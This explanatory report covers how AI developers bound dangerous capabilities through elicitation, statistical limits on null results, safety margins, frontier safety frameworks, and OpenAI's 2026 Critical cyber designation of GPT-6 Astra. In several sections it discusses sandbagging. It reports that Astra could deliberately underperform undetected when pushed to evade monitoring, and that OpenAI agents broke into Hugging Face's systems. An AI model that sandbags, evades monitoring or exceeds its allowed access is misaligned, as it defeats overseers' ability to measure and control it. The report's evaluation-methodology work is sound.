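The developer should first check whether the weakened variant outscored the optimistic one, because that would undermine the ceiling wherever the threshold lies. Suppose the weakened variant completes 45 of 100 tasks and the optimistic variant completes 38. The standard error of the difference is about seven points, so chance could easily explain the gap. If the scores were 60 and 38, the gap would be more than three standard errors, and the evaluators should look for a cause, starting with the transcripts of tasks that only the weakened variant solved. Fine-tuning may have damaged the optimistic variant, the optimistic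 variant may still refuse some requests, or a bug may have cut off its instructions.

The 60% is still a valid floor if the successes are genuine. But the evaluators can't call it the ceiling, because the weakened variant has no advantage over the actor.

If both ends of the bracket are above the threshold, the model needs its safeguards straight away. The ceiling still helps the developer judge how strong the safeguards must be and whether the model might also have crossed a higher threshold.

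When the threshold falls between the two ends of the bracket, more tests are worthwhile only if they could move one end past it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group can decide after automated tests that a model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for further testing through a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. OpenAI also plans to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

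### The dispute over ceilings

A developer needs a ceiling to conclude that a model is below a threshold, and researchers disagree about whether evaluations can provide one. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything a model can do. They also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up skills from its prompt. A model that fails a dangerous task because it lacks one component skill might learn that skill during use. Even a model that narrowly fails every component might reach the required level the same way.

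Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, argues that evaluators can justify a capability ceiling for stated adversaries and a fixed deployment, because they only need to do better than those adversaries and can adopt any better scaffold that outside researchers publish. Clymer treats the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question.

Some evaluators take a position between these two. They expect to forecast a range for what an actor could achieve with, for example, $1 million to spend on elicitation in four years' time, though they don't expect anyone to prove that no future technique will bring out a dangerous ability. A developer would act if the top of the 95% range crossed its threshold. To make such forecasts credible, evaluators would record how much money, labour and computing power they had used, estimate what 10 or 100 times as much would achieve, and check how wrong their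 earlier estimates had been.

The dispute is partly about what "upper bound" means. Barnett and Thiergart's upper bound covers anything the model could do under any method, including methods nobody has invented, while Clymer's covers C(a, b), the best a given actor could get from the model with a given budget. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess an existing model's misuse risk if they were better than attackers at finding its dangerous abilities. That is close to Clymer's claim about human adversaries.

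They differ more on whether evaluators meet this condition in practice. Barnett and Thiergart considered it extremely likely that 2024 evaluations overlooked important routes to harm or under-elicited the models. Whether evaluators meet the condition depends on the adversary. A developer's team can probably outperform amateurs, but a state's best abilities are classified, so evaluators don't know what they would have to beat. States may also be able to steal the weights.

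The disagreement is deepest when evaluators have to bound what a model might do autonomously. Barnett and Thiergart argue that fine-tuning can't bring out superhuman skills, because nobody can supply the examples. Clymer thinks that a good theory of why training removes sandbagging, checked on a few different kinds of deliberately weakened model, could provide reasonably strong evidence. He concedes that such checks can't cover an ability that researchers have no way of demonstrating. The auditing game, in which one correct solution restored the sandbagging models' full performance, supports Clymer's view for tasks with clear answers, but it offers no evidence about skills that no person or model can demonstrate.

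A forecast range has a different problem, because it is reliable only if past errors are a guide to future ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that a breakthrough, even one in elicitation alone, could cause a sudden jump. The high forecast for Cybench was 16 points too low after a year, which shows that a method can work on older models and then fail. Evaluators could widen their next range to allow for that miss, but a range that covers every plausible jump may be too wide to rule anything out.

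The two sides therefore have little left to dispute when the model is secured and the adversary is an amateur. A ceiling is defensible there if the evaluators show their advantage over the adversary. Nobody has yet made the case for a ceiling when the adversary is a state, or when the model is autonomous and might be sandbagging.

### What a failure to find an ability is worth

A test that finds nothing should reduce the evaluators' belief that a model is dangerous, but by how much depends on the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for the size of the change. Let q₁ be the probability that the study reports the ability if the model has it, and q₀ the probability that it reports the ability if the model lacks it. The likelihood ratio of a null result is

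Λ = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

The new odds that the model has the ability are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. Suppose the evaluators start with a belief of 30%, or odds of 0.3 / 0.7, which is 0.43, and the study has a false-positive rate of 5%. If the study would detect the ability 80% of the time, Λ is 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21, and a negative result lowers the odds to 0.09 and the belief to about 8%. If it would detect the ability only 30% of the time, Λ is 0.70 / 0.95, or 0.74, and a negative result lowers the belief only to 24%.

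| Chance of detecting the ability | Belief after a null result | Belief after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 89% |
| 80% | 8% | 87% |
| 50% | 18% | 81% |
| 30% | 24% | 72% |
| 5% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, the study is as likely to report the ability in a model that lacks it as in one that has it, so neither result changes the probability that the model has the ability. The right-hand column shows why evaluators should also check their successes. With a false-positive rate of 5%, even a good study that finds the ability leaves a 13% chance that the model lacks it. Reading the successful transcripts for leaked answers and grading errors lowers the false-positive rate and makes the floor more reliable.

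Evaluators can estimate q₁ by running the study on a control model with a known hidden ability, but Kaur observes that almost no laboratory reports the result. The estimate may also be too high for the model being evaluated. Suppose a model with the ability has a 25% chance of hiding it completely, and the study would otherwise detect it 80% of the time. The overall detection rate is then 60%, and a null result lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 30% to 15%, instead of to 8%.

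Repeating the study helps only if the repetitions can fail for different reasons. Five independent studies that each detect the ability 30% of the time will together detect it about 80% of the time. But if the model might be hiding the ability, even five null results from a study that detects it 80% of the time leave about a 12% probability that the model has it. An evaluator who wrongly treated those five results as independent would report less than 0.02%.

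Kaur warns against a similar mistake, counting dependent prompts as separate trials. If an expert sends a model 100 prompts and adapts each to the last reply, that is one trial. A second trial requires a fresh start, with a different person or random seed.

The developer still has to decide how low the probability of danger must be to justify release. Let K be how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a release unnecessarily. In Kaur's analysis, release is justified when the odds of danger are no more than 1/K. The 8% result would justify release only if K were about 11 or less, and the 24% result only if it were about 3 or less. If K is 100, the probability has to fall below about 1%. From a starting belief of 30%, that would take three independent null results at a detection rate of 80%, or 13 at a rate of 30%.

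### The evidential ceiling

Kaur also asks how much any one result could change belief, given a limited testing budget. She calls the maximum the evidential ceiling, which is separate from a ceiling on the model's capability. On a benchmark of n prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is n harmless replies. Evaluators can't raise this ceiling by rescoring or regrouping the same replies.

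To calculate it, Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful output, p and half of p. The table gives the number of independent prompts needed, with no harmful replies, to reduce the odds of the higher rate:

| Higher rate | To halve the odds | To cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

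AdvBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. It can therefore provide useful evidence about a failure that happens once in 100 replies, but very little about one that happens once in 10,000. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 prompts, a benchmark can't halve the odds for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Using a more discriminating test takes fewer resources than enlarging a benchmark. In an illustration by Kaur, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless replies on a benchmark where a dangerous model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones is much less informative, but a published attack success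 rate doesn't distinguish it from the first because both succeed equally often against dangerous models.

Kaur acknowledges that the numbers in these examples are assumptions, and the underlying mathematics dates from 1983. Harmful-output rates depend on both a model's ability and its willingness, so evaluators who want to bound ability need to apply the formula to a helpful-only model's success rate.

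### Zero successes in n trials

If the model never succeeds, evaluators can calculate an upper confidence limit without a starting belief. With a true success rate of p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α and solving for p gives the exact one-sided limit:

p_max = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. Zero successes in 100 trials gives a limit of about 3%, and zero in 520 gives 0.57%. Evaluators need 299 trials without a success to get the limit below 1%.

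The limit applies to a single attempt. If the true success rate is at the limit, the chance of n failures in a row is exactly 5%, so an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluators did could have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's overall chance is below 10%, evaluators need about 28 times as many failed trials as the attacker will make attempts. For an attacker who tries 50 times, that is more than 1,400 trials.

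The formula also assumes independent trials, but benchmarks often include several versions of one prompt. A common correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. This correction is an approximation, so Kaur recommends reporting both the exact limit for the actual number of trials and a limit from a model of the dependence between them.

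The choice of what to count can obscure a result. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't say how many were harmful. Kaur points out that readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

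None of these limits applies outside the test without further argument.

### Setting the safety margin

A margin has to cover the errors that the confidence interval leaves out. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 50%, and the optimistic variant completes 30 of 100 tasks, with an upper confidence limit of 40%. When the developer retests its older models with newer tools, their scores typically rise by about eight points in six months. If the developer plans to retest this model in six months, it needs a margin of at least eight points, which raises the ceiling to 48%, just below the threshold. If it waits a year, the same trend adds 16 points and raises the ceiling to 56%, so the model no longer passes. The developer would then have to retest after about seven months or require stronger safeguards now.

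Elicitation doesn't have to be perfect if the margin is large enough. Clymer makes this point about sandbagging, which training may remove mostly but not completely. But the margin has to be at least as large as the possible error. A ten-point margin would cover the error from a slightly clumsy prompt, but not from a model that is sandbagging by 40 points. Evaluators have to rule out large hidden abilities separately.

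Developers can also build the margin into the threshold by setting the score that triggers further review well below the level they consider dangerous. OpenAI's framework uses "indicative thresholds", scores the company chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. A lower threshold lets the developer tolerate more under-elicitation, but it also means investigating harmless models more often.

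Some developers have instead relied on a gap between milder abilities and dangerous ones. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the first versions of Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both discussed such a "safety buffer". The developer tests for a precursor, an ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and prepares safeguards once it finds the precursor. This fails if the dangerous ability follows the precursor before the next test, or if both appear together, as could happen when a better scaffold improves both at once.

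### What the frameworks require

Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should approximate the full capability that the assumed adversary could extract. They use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators should also fine-tune the model. If a model is sandbagging, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or to use a conservative upper bound.

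The framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because techniques keep improving. But it also lets the Safety Advisory Group conclude that a model is below a threshold when its scores stay under the indicative thresholds, which in effect uses a lower bound as an upper bound. This is reasonable only if the indicative thresholds are low enough to allow for the improvements OpenAI expects, and the framework's rules for these decisions set no numerical margin.

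These rules date from April 2025 and may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to revise them. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Anthropic has moved towards published arguments about risk. The first version of its policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. It substantially revised the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and includes rules for Risk Reports and their external review. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to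 request such a review and has had to approve the choice of reviewers. A reviewer with enough access could test the assumptions behind a ceiling, which readers of a system card usually can't do.

The EU's Code of Practice includes a safety margin in its "similarly safe or safer" rule. Under the code, developers should also at least match the elicitation of the relevant misuse actors. If they only match it, any small mistake leaves the measured score too low, so a ceiling requires stronger elicitation than the code's minimum. According to GovAI, company frameworks have been a foundation for regulation, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act.

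### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI had to act on unresolved evidence in August 2026, before it released GPT-6 Astra. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

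On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, citing several days of preliminary evaluations and expert opinion. It had assessed its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level.

The threshold was inside the bracket. OpenAI responded by tightening security and monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new controls. This was less than the framework requires at Critical, where development has to stop until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but it attributes that pause to a separate incident, in which other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not all of the slowdown can therefore be counted as a response to Astra's test results.

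"Cannot rule out" is hard to interpret without a standard of evidence. On Barnett and Thiergart's view, evaluators could never strictly rule out a dangerous ability in any model. The phrase becomes useful if a developer states how probable danger must be before it will act. If a wrong release would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the developer should act when that probability reaches about 1%. OpenAI's August statement gave no such figure.

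On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. It described several kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the material in training.
- OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. These flaws had become public more recently. Astra gained the ability to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days.
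- In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that isolates it from the rest of the computer. In a well-protected operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

The new successes raised the floor. OpenAI didn't need a ceiling to make the designation, and better elicitation could only have strengthened the case for it. The results came from a configuration with special access for defensive security work, so they don't show what an ordinary user could get from the released product.

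An outsider can still question how well the evidence matches the definition. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems and to work without human intervention, while OpenAI's account describes expert-led assessments and a small number of targets. A reader would need to know how many systems the experts tried, how many Astra failed to break, and what help the experts gave. OpenAI resolved that uncertainty cautiously because the ability could do harm.

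In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that in later tests, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't weaken the evidence for the Critical designation, because a model can't produce a working exploit by underperforming. But it affects future ceilings. If a similar model scores low, evaluators can't rely on reading its reasoning to show that it was trying.

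### A checklist for published brackets

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm measurement reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the documents described how much the trials depended on one another. Published brackets will therefore often have gaps, and the table lists suggested ways to treat them.

| Question for the developer | If there is no clear answer |
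|---|---|
| Which actor, budget and task does the ceiling cover? | Don't apply it to any particular attacker |
| What advantage did the evaluators have over that actor? | Treat the "ceiling" as another floor |
| Did the weakened variant win on any individual skill? | Don't assume that the order holds for every skill |
| Is the tested checkpoint the one the developer released? | Look for a comparison between the two before using either end |
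| How many successes and independent trials were there, and what counted as one trial? | Ignore small differences and don't rely on a clean result |
| How often does the method find a known hidden ability, and how often does it raise a false alarm? | Give a null result little weight |
| What did the evaluators do about sandbagging, besides reading transcripts? | Assume that the ceiling could be much too low |
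| What evidence connects the test to the real task? | Limit the conclusion to the test |
| Did the developer fix the threshold and margin in advance, and which errors does the margin cover? | Recalculate with a larger margin and see whether the conclusion changes |
| When does the result expire, and what would trigger an earlier retest? | Treat the ceiling as out of date once better tools or a new version appear |
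| Who checked the result, and could the developer have blocked publication? | Treat it as the developer's own claim |
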